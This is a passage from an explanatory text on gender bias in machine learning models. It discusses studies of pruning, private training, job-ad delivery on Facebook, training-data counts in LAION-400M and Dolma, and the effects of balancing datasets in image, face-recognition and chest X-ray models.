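Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, trained networks to say whether celebrities in the photograph collection CelebA had blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training pictures and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The errors changed as follows:

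| | Full network | 95% of weights removed | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other men wrongly called blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 50% |
| Other women wrongly called blond | 4.12% | 4.39% | 6% |
| Blond men missed | 62.65% | 67.92% | 8% |
| Blond women missed | 19.09% | 26.78% | 40% |
| All errors, men | 2.37% | 2.95% | 24% |
| All errors, women | 7.15% | 8.92% | 25% |

Hooker and colleagues stress the 50% rise in false positives for men and link it to the shortage of blond men in the data. The rest of the table fits that explanation less well. If rarity alone explained the effect, pruning should have made the network miss many more blond men, but misses rose much more for women. Total errors grew by almost exactly the same proportion for both. The gap in error rates widened from 4.8 to 6.0 percentage points, with women having the higher rate. Pruning affected women and men differently,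 but which gender it hurt more depends on the kind of error.

A later study found that much of the damage is avoidable. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) also used CelebA, but they trained their networks for longer and chose which weights to remove by comparing weights across the whole network instead of within each layer. They could remove 90 to 95% of the weights without significantly increasing bias, but beyond 95%, bias amplification grew noticeably. Their main measure compared the gender pattern in the network's answers with the pattern in the correct labels, whereas the earlier study counted errors, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

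In the same experiments, one design choice affected bias more than moderate pruning did. Some networks learned to predict a single feature of a face, while others learned all 40 of CelebA's features together from the same photographs. Without pruning, the networks that learned only "oval face" amplified its link with gender by 0.15, compared with 0.04 for those that learned all 40. For "big nose" the figures were 0.11 and 0.03. Iofinova and colleagues suggest that predicting many features helps a network form a richer description of each face, so that it relies less on gender. The 39 extra labels for each photograph can fairly be counted as extra data, but they add no women or men to the dataset, and nobody chose them to correct an imbalance.

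Adjusting the thresholds also helped. The networks gave the rarer answer for each feature too seldom, so the researchers moved each threshold until that answer appeared about as often as it should. The adjustment used no information about gender, but it almost eliminated bias amplification in networks with up to 90% of their weights removed.

Pruning can even help auditors deal with the missing labels that Hooker describes. Pictures that full and pruned networks classify differently are usually hard ones, and people from rare groups appear disproportionately often among hard pictures. Auditors can therefore start with the pictures on which the networks differ, before anyone has labelled the collection by gender.

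### Adding noise to protect privacy

Differentially private training protects the people in the data by limiting how much any one person's record can influence the model, which makes it hard to work out from the model what that record contained. In ordinary training, each example changes the weights in the direction that would reduce the model's error on that example. Private training scales down any change that exceeds a fixed limit and then adds random noise.

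Both steps disadvantage unusual examples more. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits after removing most of the 8s. Early in training, the average pull from the 8s had a length of about 12, compared with less than 3 for common digits. A limit of 1 shortens a pull of 12 by eleven twelfths and a pull of 3 by two thirds, so the 8s lose more of the influence the network needs to learn them. Privacy protection reduced the share of 8s the network recognised from 97% to 77%, and the share of 2s from 99% to 98%.

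The paper measured a gap between people with darker and lighter skin, after the researchers had trained one of its programs on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and only 500 darker-skinned ones. It is sometimes cited as evidence about gender, although only because that program guessed gender from faces.

The evidence on women and men is more mixed. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) compared the sexes in American records of income, bar exam results and re-arrests. Privacy protection made fairness worse on some datasets and measures but not on others. On the income records, it widened the gap between women and men in accuracy but not in another standard measure of performance. An earlier team had suggested that choosing training settings specifically for private models would solve the problem. Demelius and colleagues found that this often gave a better balance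 between accuracy and fairness but did not reliably remove the gap.

The data view partly explains this, since accuracy falls most on rare examples and better sampling would make them less rare. But according to Demelius and colleagues, other researchers have found uneven losses between groups of equal size, and even a larger group can lose more accuracy if its examples are more complicated. The safest conclusion is that privacy protection can widen a gender gap beyond what the data alone would produce, and that builders have to measure the effect each time.

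### Who gets to see a job advertisement

A company can also create gender bias after a model is finished, by what it uses the model for. Online job advertising is the clearest example. An employer who buys an advertisement on Facebook decides who may see it, but the platform decides who does. Each time somebody opens a page, the platform holds an instant auction among the advertisers who want that person's attention. Facebook has described its ranking roughly as

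total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. An advertisement can therefore fail to reach women because their estimated action rate is lower, or because other advertisers bid more for them.

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker describe an advertisement for careers in science and technology that they ran in 191 countries. They made it equally available to women and men, but over 20% more men than women saw it. This happened because young women are a valuable audience and other advertisers bid more to reach them, so a system that looks for the cheapest views will find more of them among men. Lack of interest does not explain the gap, since women who saw the advertisement were more likely than men to click on it.

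For example, if a view costs 1 cent for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman, an employer who spends $30 on each gender will get 3,000 views from men and 2,000 from women. A program set to buy as many views as possible for $60 will spend most of it on men, which widens the gap.

This is the strongest case against the view that biased data is always the main cause. Women would have seen the advertisement less often even if no model had learned that science is for men and the platform's records of who wants a career in science had been perfectly balanced. The prices reflect an unequal society in some ways, but they are not training data. Instructing the platform to show the advertisement to equal numbers of women and men would have closed the gap, but it would have cost the advertiser more.

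In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues studied how predictions affect who sees an advertisement. They bought advertisements on Facebook with the same target audience and budget, so any difference in who saw them came from the advertisements' content and the platform's decisions. In the most skewed cases, advertisements for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, and advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

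They also made some pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the image. The platform showed these advertisements to nearly the same mix of women and men as the visible versions. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so the platform's software must have classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

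Biased training data is a plausible explanation here. A program that predicts interest presumably learned from what people clicked on before, and if men clicked more often on pictures of machinery, it will send similar pictures to men, which would be historical bias. Outsiders can't check this because the platform doesn't publish its model or records. But clicks are also a questionable label for deciding who should hear about a job. A woman may never have clicked on an advertisement for lumber work because nobody showed her one.

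Deployment can then bias the next round of data. If 90 men and 10 women see an advertisement and a tenth of each group click, the platform will record nine clicks from men and one from a woman. A program that learns from clicks alone, without adjusting for who saw the advertisement, will rate men as nine times as interested, because an earlier decision about delivery biased the data.

A platform might argue that some skew in who sees job advertisements reflects different qualifications among women and men. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann (2021) tested this defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. They advertised pairs of jobs that required the same qualifications at companies with different proportions of women in their workforces. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where nearly all drivers are men, and at Instacart,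 where many more are women. Facebook showed the Domino's advertisement to an audience with a larger share of men than the Instacart one. They found no such difference on LinkedIn, which suggests that a large platform can deliver job advertisements without this skew.

### The findings against Meta

In 2025 two European equality bodies considered whether such skews are discrimination. Both cases arose from test advertisements by Global Witness, a campaign group. In an earlier British test, the group had placed job advertisements on Facebook without specifying which gender should see them. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the mechanic advertisement, and women made up 95% of those who saw the nursery nurse advertisement.

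In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had discriminated by gender in how it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. Global Witness had brought the case with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. In October 2025 the Défenseur des droits, the French public body that handles discrimination complaints, similarly found indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage without adequate justification. It recommended that Meta make its delivery of job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report what it had done. Meta said it disagreed with the decision.

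Neither body can fine a company, so the findings matter mainly as pressure on Meta and as support for later court cases. Meta has changed its delivery system under stronger pressure. In 2022, it settled a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone who was eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to make the two groups more similar. Meta said it would extend the system to job advertisements in the United States. The system can correct delivery without first removing the bias from click records.

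The European bodies did not have to decide whether past clicks, auction prices or something else caused the skew. Indirect discrimination requires only that women and men had unequal chances of seeing a job ad and that the company could not justify the difference. A company in that position can't defend itself by saying its algorithm only learned from what users did.

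## How much of a model's gender bias its data predicts

Most companies that sell AI systems, like Meta, keep their training data private, so measuring how much of a model's gender bias its data predicts requires a model with public training data and a way to count the women and men in it. A few open collections of photographs and text now make this possible. The studies that use them measure stereotyped associations, such as how often an image generator draws a nurse as a woman. They don't measure error gaps or unequal allocation, and they count only women and men.

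### Correlation and R-squared

Suppose an image generator learned from a collection of photographs, and a researcher counts the women in both.

| Occupation | Women in the photographs | Women in the generated images | Prediction from the photographs | Miss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 20% | 35% | 20% | 15 |
| Baker | 40% | 25% | 40% | 15 |
| Teacher | 60% | 45% | 60% | 15 |
| Librarian | 80% | 95% | 80% | 15 |

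These pairs of numbers have a correlation of 0.83, which measures how closely they follow a straight line. A correlation is 1 if all the pairs lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling one, and 0 if there is no straight-line trend.

R-squared, written R², compares two ways of guessing the generator's output. Someone who knows nothing about the photographs can do no better than guess the average, 50%, for every occupation. Those guesses miss by 15, 25, 5 and 45 points, and the squares of the misses add up to 2,900. Someone who has counted the photographs can use the straight line that fits best, which in this example predicts the same share as in the photographs. Each of those predictions misses by 15 points, and the squares add up to 900. So

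R² = 1 − 900/2,900 = 0.69

Using the data to predict the model's gender bias removes 69% of the squared error. When the prediction comes from one straight line, R² is the square of the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation unexplained.

R² measures only how well the data predicts the differences between occupations. If the share of women in the generated images had been 10 percentage points lower in every occupation, the best-fit line would also be 10 points lower, but each occupation would be just as far from it and R² would still be 0.69. So this figure does not mean that the data accounts for 69% of the women missing from the images.

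### Two hundred million people in LAION-400M

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million web images, each with its accompanying text. Developers have trained many image models on it, but it came without any record of who was in the pictures. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) supplied one in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They used a detection program to draw a box around every person and discarded boxes less than 30 pixels wide or high, which left about 200 million people in 108 million images.

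To label these people's perceived gender, the researchers had three AI models judge a sample of 3 million boxes. They picked 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed, with some exceptions for boxes that held both women and men, and trained a smaller program on them to label the rest. Two people who checked 648 images found no case where the program had confused a woman with a man, although it sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when they thought the image showed too little to tell. About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women.

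To measure bias in the data, Girrbach and colleagues took a published list of words for social roles and occupations, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that appeared in at least 100 captions. For each word, they found the images whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women.

They compared this share with the bias of two kinds of model. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in such a way that a picture and its caption end up close together. The bias of CLIP for a word c is

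d(c) = (average cosine of c with images of women − average cosine of c with images of men) / (standard deviation of the cosine over all the images)

This resembles the effect size in Caliskan's word test, but with photographs instead of names. R² was 0.71 when the researchers used photographs of people from LAION-400M itself, and 0.64 and 0.57 when they used two other collections. Twelve versions of CLIP gave similar results.

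The other model was Stable Diffusion. The researchers put each word into a prompt, such as "a picture of a sailor", and kept only images of a single person whom another program could label as female or male. They stopped after 100 such images or 500 attempts. The bias was the share of women among these images. R² was 0.64 for one version of the model and 0.63 for another. Both versions were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection, so LAION-400M was only a stand-in for their real training data.

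These figures are high for such a crude count, which considers only whether a word appears together with a woman or a man. Girrbach and colleagues also compared the models' bias directly with the training data, which Caliskan's study of word vectors did not do. They say the count predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. More exactly, it predicts that share of the variation in bias from one word to another.

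### The variation that the count leaves unexplained

Some of the unexplained variation comes from the measurement, so the bias can't simply be divided into two thirds from the data and one third from the model's design. With the same CLIP model and training data, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending only on the choice of test photographs.

R² also depends on the choice of words. It was lower for a second list of 356 words, which Girrbach and colleagues attribute to general terms, such as adjectives, that often appear in captions that aren't about people. If "bright" usually describes a kitchen, the gender of the person in the kitchen does little to predict which gender the model will give a bright person.

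The data predicted CLIP's bias least well within two small groups of words, 59 about crime and 42 about personality, where the correlations were positive but low. Nearly all the crime words leaned towards men in both the captions and CLIP. The data therefore gave the right direction for almost every crime word but poorly predicted which ones leaned furthest. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the low correlations to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that the crime words differed too little from one another in the data to predict much of the variation in CLIP.

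Some of the remainder probably comes from patterns in the data that the count misses. Suppose images captioned with the word "phlebotomist" show as many men as women, but the captions usually also contain the word "nurse". A model that associates nurses with women could then associate phlebotomists with women too, even though the count for "phlebotomist" is balanced. Girrbach and colleagues consider such indirect links the most promising subject for further research.

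Models can also associate colours with gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) examined models that take both images and text, and found that changing a single colour in an image could shift a model's internal gender association about as much as changing the category of occupation. Pink shifted it towards women, probably because pink things often appear in settings associated with women in the training images. Counting women and men per caption would not capture this link between colour and gender.

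Training and design may account for some of the remainder too. Girrbach and colleagues think Stable Diffusion exaggerates the proportions in its data, so that a moderate majority becomes a large one. A curve would fit that pattern better than a straight line, but curves raised R² by only one to three points. One reason the improvement was so small is that many words that appear mostly with women in the data still produced mostly images of men. A rule that favours the most likely answer can't explain this, since it would have made the share of women even larger than in the data. CLIP similarly placed words that appeared about equally with women and men somewhat closer to men.

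The researchers suggest that CLIP treats men as the default because the whole collection contains more men than women. If so, this tendency also comes from the data, but from its overall balance rather than the captions for any one word. They say the training method and the way it samples examples might also have an influence, but they could test this only by retraining CLIP from scratch. An R² of 0.64 is therefore best read as how much one simple count can predict. A better description of the same data might predict more, so the other 36% does not measure the contribution of design.

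### Occupations in a language model's text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes Dolma, the training text of its language model OLMo, so the same comparison can be made for text. In *How far can bias go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations. They counted how often the occupation appeared in a sentence with female words or with male words such as "he" and "husband".

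Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women made up a smaller share in Dolma's text than in the American workforce, so the dataset exaggerates an existing inequality.

The researchers then gave the base model, which has had only pretraining, 23 unfinished sentences about each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They collected 50 continuations of each sentence under four settings and calculated women's share of the continuations that contained words for only one gender. This share correlated strongly with women's share in Dolma, whichever sentence or setting they used.

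Despite the strong correlation, women's share of the people in an occupation was on average 8.5 percentage points lower in the model's output than in Dolma, its training text. It was 15.7 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry and 12.6 points lower among doctors, nurses and other health practitioners. It was higher only in cleaning and housekeeping. Occupations were also further from an even gender split in the model's output, by 35 points on average compared with 25 in Dolma. An occupation in which 75% of the people are men is 25 points from an even split.

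A shift towards one gender differs from an exaggeration of every occupation's existing gender imbalance, and no single measure detects both. Two hypothetical models illustrate this.

| | Women in the data | Model with 5 points fewer women everywhere | Model with every lean half as large again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Baker | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Teacher | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| Librarian | 80% | 75% | 95% |
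| R² | | 1 | 1 |
| Average change in women's share | | −5 points | 0 |
| Average change in distance from an even split | | 0 | +10 points |

The data predicts both models perfectly as measured by R², but neither model reproduces the data. Thaler and colleagues call any rise in women's share "amplification" and any fall "de-amplification", so their amplification figures measure shifts towards or away from women. Only the last row of the table shows bias amplification in the usual sense.

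Thaler and colleagues also tested two versions of OLMo further trained to follow instructions. Their correlation with Dolma was only moderate to low, and women's share was 10.5 points higher than in Dolma in one version and 27.1 points higher in the other. The second version was on average 25 points from an even split, the same as Dolma, but women were the majority in most occupations.

The comparison between the base model and these versions is less reliable, because the researchers changed the prompts as well as the model. The base model continued sentences like "The plumber works", while the others received requests like "Describe the profile of a person who works as a plumber." A request to describe a particular person may result in a woman more or less often than an unfinished sentence does. Within each model, switching between prompts of the same type made little difference to women's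 share. But the researchers didn't give any model both types, so some of the 27 points could be due to the prompts.

A study of a newer model suggests that the overall shift is real and hard to predict from counts. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) prompted versions of OLMo 3 to write short life stories of workers without specifying their gender. Even the base version wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest, in nearly all of 84 occupations. Thaler and colleagues found the reverse with the older base model, although the two studies used different prompts.

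Gadhia and colleagues looked at 15 of these occupations in the text used for the first stage of post-training. Most of the 15 appeared mainly with men in that text, and female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones overall. Yet that stage multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.3, and by the last stage the odds were 3.1 times those of the base model. If half of the base model's characters in an occupation were women, the share would rise to 70% after the first stage and 76% after the last.

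The inherited ranking of occupations survived, with secretaries and nurses the most likely to be women and carpenters and mechanics the least. The overall proportion of women rose, even though the occupation counts predicted that this stage would lower it. The researchers did not count the pretraining text or the data for the later stages, so other data may still explain part of the shift.

### Why a quarter of engineers became a tenth

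Models can appear to exaggerate the gender bias in their training data, which is puzzling if they learn to match that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that much of the apparent exaggeration came from comparing generated images with training images whose captions differed from the prompts.

They examined 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each one, they generated 500 images from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with 500 training images whose captions contained the word "engineer". A program labelled the perceived gender of each face, and the researchers discarded faces about which it was unsure. They then calculated

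amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. In their example, 25% of the engineers in the training images were women, but only 10% of those in the generated images were. The lean towards men had grown from 25 points to 40, an amplification of 15. Across all occupations and prompts, the average was 12.57 points.

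But more than half of the training captions mentioned the person's gender, and the prompts never did. Women made up 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender, but only 10% of those whose captions did not. They also made up 10% of the engineers in the generated images, so the model did not amplify the bias relative to captions that left gender out.

The two groups of captions differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as with "male nurse". Captions mentioned gender for 68% of the female mechanics and 30% of the male ones. If 20 of 100 photographed mechanics are women, removing every caption that mentions gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so women's share falls from 20% to about 10%. A model that learns the word "mechanic" from the remaining captions will draw a woman about 10% of the time.

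Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Some training captions with the word "president" referred to presidents of companies or basketball teams, while the generator produced images of heads of state, often American ones. The researchers therefore also selected, for each occupation, the 500 captions whose wording was closest to the prompts.

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in points |
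|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that do not mention gender | 4.35 |

When the researchers used the training captions as prompts, amplification fell to 0.68 points. This test was partly too easy because some captions specify gender, and a generator asked for a "female mechanic" will nearly always draw a woman. For captions that did not mention gender, amplification was still small, at 2.05 points.

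Seshadri and colleagues narrowed the training captions by their wording, which is what the generator receives, and not by who was in the pictures. This makes their result harder to dismiss as the product of narrowing the captions until some matched the output. Their explanation may also account for part of the 8.5-point fall in women's share in OLMo. The phrase "female plumber" in Dolma would count towards women, but a model continuing "The plumber works" cannot put "female" before "plumber".

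The finding supports the data view more than the view that models add bias of their own, but it doesn't make the result any better for users. When they ask for an engineer, they still get a woman only one time in ten, although one in four engineers in the collection is a woman. An auditor who counted those engineers would have expected far more women than users see. To predict the output, the auditor would also need to know how people will write their prompts.

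Some amplification remains unexplained. It fell to 1.11 points for the prompt "A photo of the face of" but was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Attorneys were mostly men in portraits but mostly women in photos "at work", so changing a few words of the prompt can reverse a model's apparent bias. This may reflect different kinds of photographs in the training data, but the researchers did not establish that.

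Seshadri and colleagues also left out occupations that leaned towards one gender in the training images and the other in the generated ones. That makes sense for a measure of exaggeration, but it excludes the pattern that Girrbach and colleagues reported, where words that appear mostly with women produce mostly images of men. For some occupations, the gap between the generated images and the training data may therefore be larger than the 4.35-point average.

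To process prompts, Stable Diffusion uses the text half of a CLIP model that OpenAI trained on unpublished data. Some of the generator's gender bias may come from that data, which nobody counted.

### Whether the data causes what it predicts

A model's gender bias may match its data only because both reflect the same society. This is a serious concern for a finished chatbot, because people write and rate its example answers. It is a much weaker concern for the CLIP models in Girrbach and colleagues' study, which learned to connect words with pictures of people from LAION-400M. These models had little else to learn about gender from, as LeCun argued of neural networks in general.

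The timing is also consistent with the data influencing a model's bias. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* that language models' stereotypes did not correlate with word patterns in their training text before training, but did soon after it began.

It is less certain which feature of the data is responsible. Photographs captioned "nurse" contain more women, but they may also contain more pink, more smiles and more of the words that appear with women elsewhere. These features vary together across occupations, so a count of women can predict a model's bias well even if the model relies mainly on the other cues. A team that added male nurses until the numbers were equal might find that the model still associated nurses with women. Even a high correlation cannot rule this out, and the only way to find out is to change the data and retrain the model.

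## What happens to gender bias when the training data is changed

In the Columbia experiment, replacing a skewed sample with a representative one removed most of the bias in engineers' programs. Developers who work with photographs or web text rarely have a representative sample to switch to. They can delete examples until women and men appear equally often, choose a different ratio of women to men, or rewrite the examples they have. Researchers have tried all three, and the results depend heavily on the method and on what the model was learning.

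### Balancing the labels on photographs

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tried the most obvious correction, giving every label the same number of women and men. They used two collections of photographs of people. COCO has labels for 80 kinds of object, and imSitu, which Zhao and colleagues had also used, has labels for activities. They trained the networks to name the objects or the activity, but not to predict gender.

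Such networks can still associate gender with their answers. To measure this stereotyped association, the researchers trained a second program, called an attacker, to guess from a picture's labels alone whether the picture showed a woman or a man. If handbags appear mostly with women, the attacker can guess "woman" from the label "handbag". Leakage is the percentage of pictures the attacker guesses correctly. Random guessing would score 50%, because the researchers tested the attacker on equal numbers of women and men.

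Dataset leakage comes from the correct labels, and model leakage comes from the network's predictions. Networks make mistakes, and random mistakes would make gender harder to guess. The researchers therefore added random errors to the correct labels until these were as inaccurate as the network, and calculated

amplification = model leakage − leakage from equally inaccurate labels

They then deleted pictures until women and men appeared about equally often with every label, and trained new networks on what remained.

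| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures of men | 16,225 | 3,078 | 14,199 | 7,342 |
| Training pictures of women | 6,601 | 3,078 | 10,102 | 7,342 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.72% | 53.15% | 68.26% | 53.99% |
| Leakage from equally inaccurate labels | 60.53% | 52.85% | 56.46% | 53.20% |
| Model leakage | 70.46% | 63.22% | 76.93% | 74.83% |
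| Amplification, in points | 9.93 | 10.37 | 20.47 | 21.63 |

After balancing, the correct labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the networks' predictions still revealed something about it. Amplification was slightly higher than before, and Wang and colleagues concluded that balancing does not meaningfully reduce it.

However, amplification compares a network with its own training labels, and balancing lowered the leakage from both. To test whether correcting the data removes bias, one has to compare the network trained on the original pictures with the one trained on the balanced pictures. Between these two networks, model leakage fell about a third of the way to chance in COCO, but less than a tenth of the way in imSitu. Even the COCO result may be too favourable, because balancing left only 6,156 of 22,826 pictures and the new network recognised objects much less accurately.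 When a network is less accurate, its predictions tend to contain less information about everything, including gender.

The attackers also got more detailed information from the networks than from the labels. A label records only whether a picture contains a handbag, while a network gives "handbag" a score. A slightly raised score can suggest that the picture shows a woman, even when the score is too low for the network to predict a handbag. This difference may explain part of the measured amplification.

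Wang and colleagues think the networks rely on cues that nobody labelled. Suppose a balanced collection has as many men as women cooking, and children appear in many of the cooking pictures. The network learns to treat a child as a sign of cooking, and no one notices because the children aren't labelled. It then receives 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, none of them cooking, with children in 300 of the women's pictures and 100 of the men's. If it wrongly answers "cooking" for 20% of the pictures with a child and 5% of the rest, it will label 95 of the women as cooking but only 65 of the men.

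### Cues that nobody labelled

A builder who discovered this could label the children and balance them too. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, investigated how many such cues there are. They use "gender artifact" to mean any visual cue that correlates with the gender of the people in a picture. To find these artifacts, they removed most of the information from pictures and trained programs to tell pictures of women from pictures of men using what was left.

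They measured success by AUC, the chance that the program gives a random picture of a woman a higher score for "female" than a random picture of a man. A program that guesses at random has an AUC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

| What the program could use in COCO | AUC |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The picture with a rectangle hiding the person | 70.8% |
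| Only the size and position of that rectangle | 58.0% |
| Only the average colour of the picture | 58.0% |

A picture's average colour, which is just three numbers for red, green and blue, can help predict whether it shows a woman or a man. Meister and colleagues think this is because many of the men are on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appear in close-up. Women filled 18% of the picture on average and men 13%. The results were similar when they used equal numbers of women and men.

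Removing the most obvious cues would leave plenty of others. Skateboards and ties are associated with men, and handbags and hair driers with women, but even ten objects chosen at random predicted gender with an AUC of 58.0%. Many of these cues are also things that a network has to recognise. Wang and colleagues had tried a method that erases gender cues from each picture. Meister and colleagues found that 76.8% of the pixels it erased were in the background rather than on the person.

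They concluded that trying to control for every gender artifact is futile. They did not claim that every artifact does harm, since a model may be able to detect gender from a patch of grass without using it in its decisions. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro, 2026) found that stronger traces of race or sex inside an X-ray model were not associated with larger gaps in performance. The model's early layers had the weakest traces of race, yet using those layers produced the largest gaps. Detectable cues make gender bias possible, but only testing the finished model can show whether it uses them.

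### Equal numbers of women's and men's faces

Face recognition programs check whether two photographs show the same person, unlike the programs in *Gender Shades*, which classified a person's gender. They can make a false match, by accepting photographs of two different people, or a false non-match, by rejecting two photographs of the same person. Studies often find that both errors are more common for women. Because the training collections contain more men, many people assumed that using equal numbers of men and women would close this gap.

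Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020), in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, tested that assumption by training 42 networks, one for each combination of two photograph collections, three training objectives and seven mixes of women and men. They measured accuracy as the share of same-person pairs that a network accepts when its threshold is set so that it wrongly accepts one in 100,000 pairs of different people. The table shows their results on police-style photographs for the best combination of collection and objective. The five training sets in the table contained the same number of people and photographs.

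| Women's share of training set | White men | White women | Men's lead | Black men | Black women | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.50% | 94.94% | 4.56 | 99.81% | 97.88% | 1.93 |
| 25% | 99.21% | 96.51% | 2.70 | 99.78% | 98.58% | 1.20 |
| 50% | 99.24% | 97.45% | 1.79 | 99.72% | 98.44% | 1.28 |
| 75% | 98.59% | 97.57% | 1.02 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 0.58 |
| 100% | 90.91% | 97.71% | −6.80 | 94.79% | 98.35% | −3.56 |

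The mix clearly matters, since training only on men gave women their lowest accuracy and training only on women reversed the gap. But equal numbers did not produce equal accuracy. In separate tests of the largest balanced sets, men had the higher accuracy in 22 of 24 comparisons. For the best combination, the smallest gap came from the set with 75% women on all four collections of test photographs. (The paper's abstract credits a mostly male set with the smallest gap, but its results show the opposite.)

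The gap sometimes narrowed mainly because accuracy fell for men. When women's share of the training data rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between white men and women shrank by 0.77 points, of which 0.65 came from lower accuracy for men. On a harder collection of celebrity photographs from the web, the same change cut men's accuracy from 51.74% to 38.23% and women's from 27.15% to 24.24%. A company that chose its training mix only to minimise the gap could therefore end up with a program that recognises women less accurately.

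Discarding men's photographs to balance the training data could also make the program worse at recognising women, depending on the training objective. With the best objective, the program recognised 99.39% of pairs of white women's photographs after training on the full collection, about two thirds of which showed men, and 99.09% after training on a balanced subset. With a simpler objective, balancing raised the figure from 83.07% to 88.42%.

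Hairstyles and face shape explain part of the gap between women and men that remained after balancing the training data. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, a 2023 review, describes an experiment with police-style photographs. The face took up 25–45% of the image for most women and 45–70% for most men, because women's faces are smaller on average and their hair more often covers their ears and cheeks. The researchers masked the outer part of every picture and matched each woman's photograph with a man's that showed about the same area of face. Black and white women then had no more false non-matches than men, and the gap for Asian women shrank.

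That experiment used the same program throughout, trained on a mostly male collection, so a shortage of women in the training data can't have been the main cause of women's extra false non-matches. This part of the gap looks like what Chen and colleagues call noise, because the photographs record less about each woman's face. More photographs of the same kind would not supply the missing information.

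False matches remained more common among women. In *Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy*, Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues (2020) found that a threshold that wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different men wrongly matched about one in 10,000 pairs of different women. Excluding photographs with make-up made it easier to match a woman with herself but also easier to confuse her with someone else. Later experiments equalised face width, variation in face height and overall proportions between women and men, but none of these changes made a noticeable difference.

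The review concludes that women's faces are inherently more alike. But the program that measured this similarity was trained mostly on men, so the measurement cannot show whether the similarity comes from the faces or from the training. The pattern remained after training from scratch on equal numbers of women and men, which makes the training a less likely explanation but does not rule it out. A newer, more accurate version trained on another collection, Glint-360K, showed the same differences between groups.

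### Chest X-rays

Balancing worked better for programs that diagnose disease. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect 14 conditions in chest X-rays. They varied women's share of the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, while keeping the total number of images the same. They also used the same number of images of each disease for women and men, so differences in how often each sex was ill could not explain the result.

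Networks trained only on images of one sex did worse on the other. When a sex supplied a quarter of the training images, average performance for that sex was still significantly lower than when it supplied half. An even split worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone.

Later studies found gaps that balancing does not close. In *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with one image per patient, because some patients in the original collections had more than a hundred. In images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), networks detected a collapsed lung better in men, even after training only on women, but in CheXpert, another large collection, they detected it better in women.

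A difference between women's and men's bodies should have affected the results in the same direction in both collections. Weng and colleagues also tested the theory that breast tissue hides part of the lungs. They cropped out the lower two fifths of every image, and the gap remained. They then trained networks on each collection and tested them on the other. Large gaps appeared only in tests on the NIH images, whichever collection the network was trained on.

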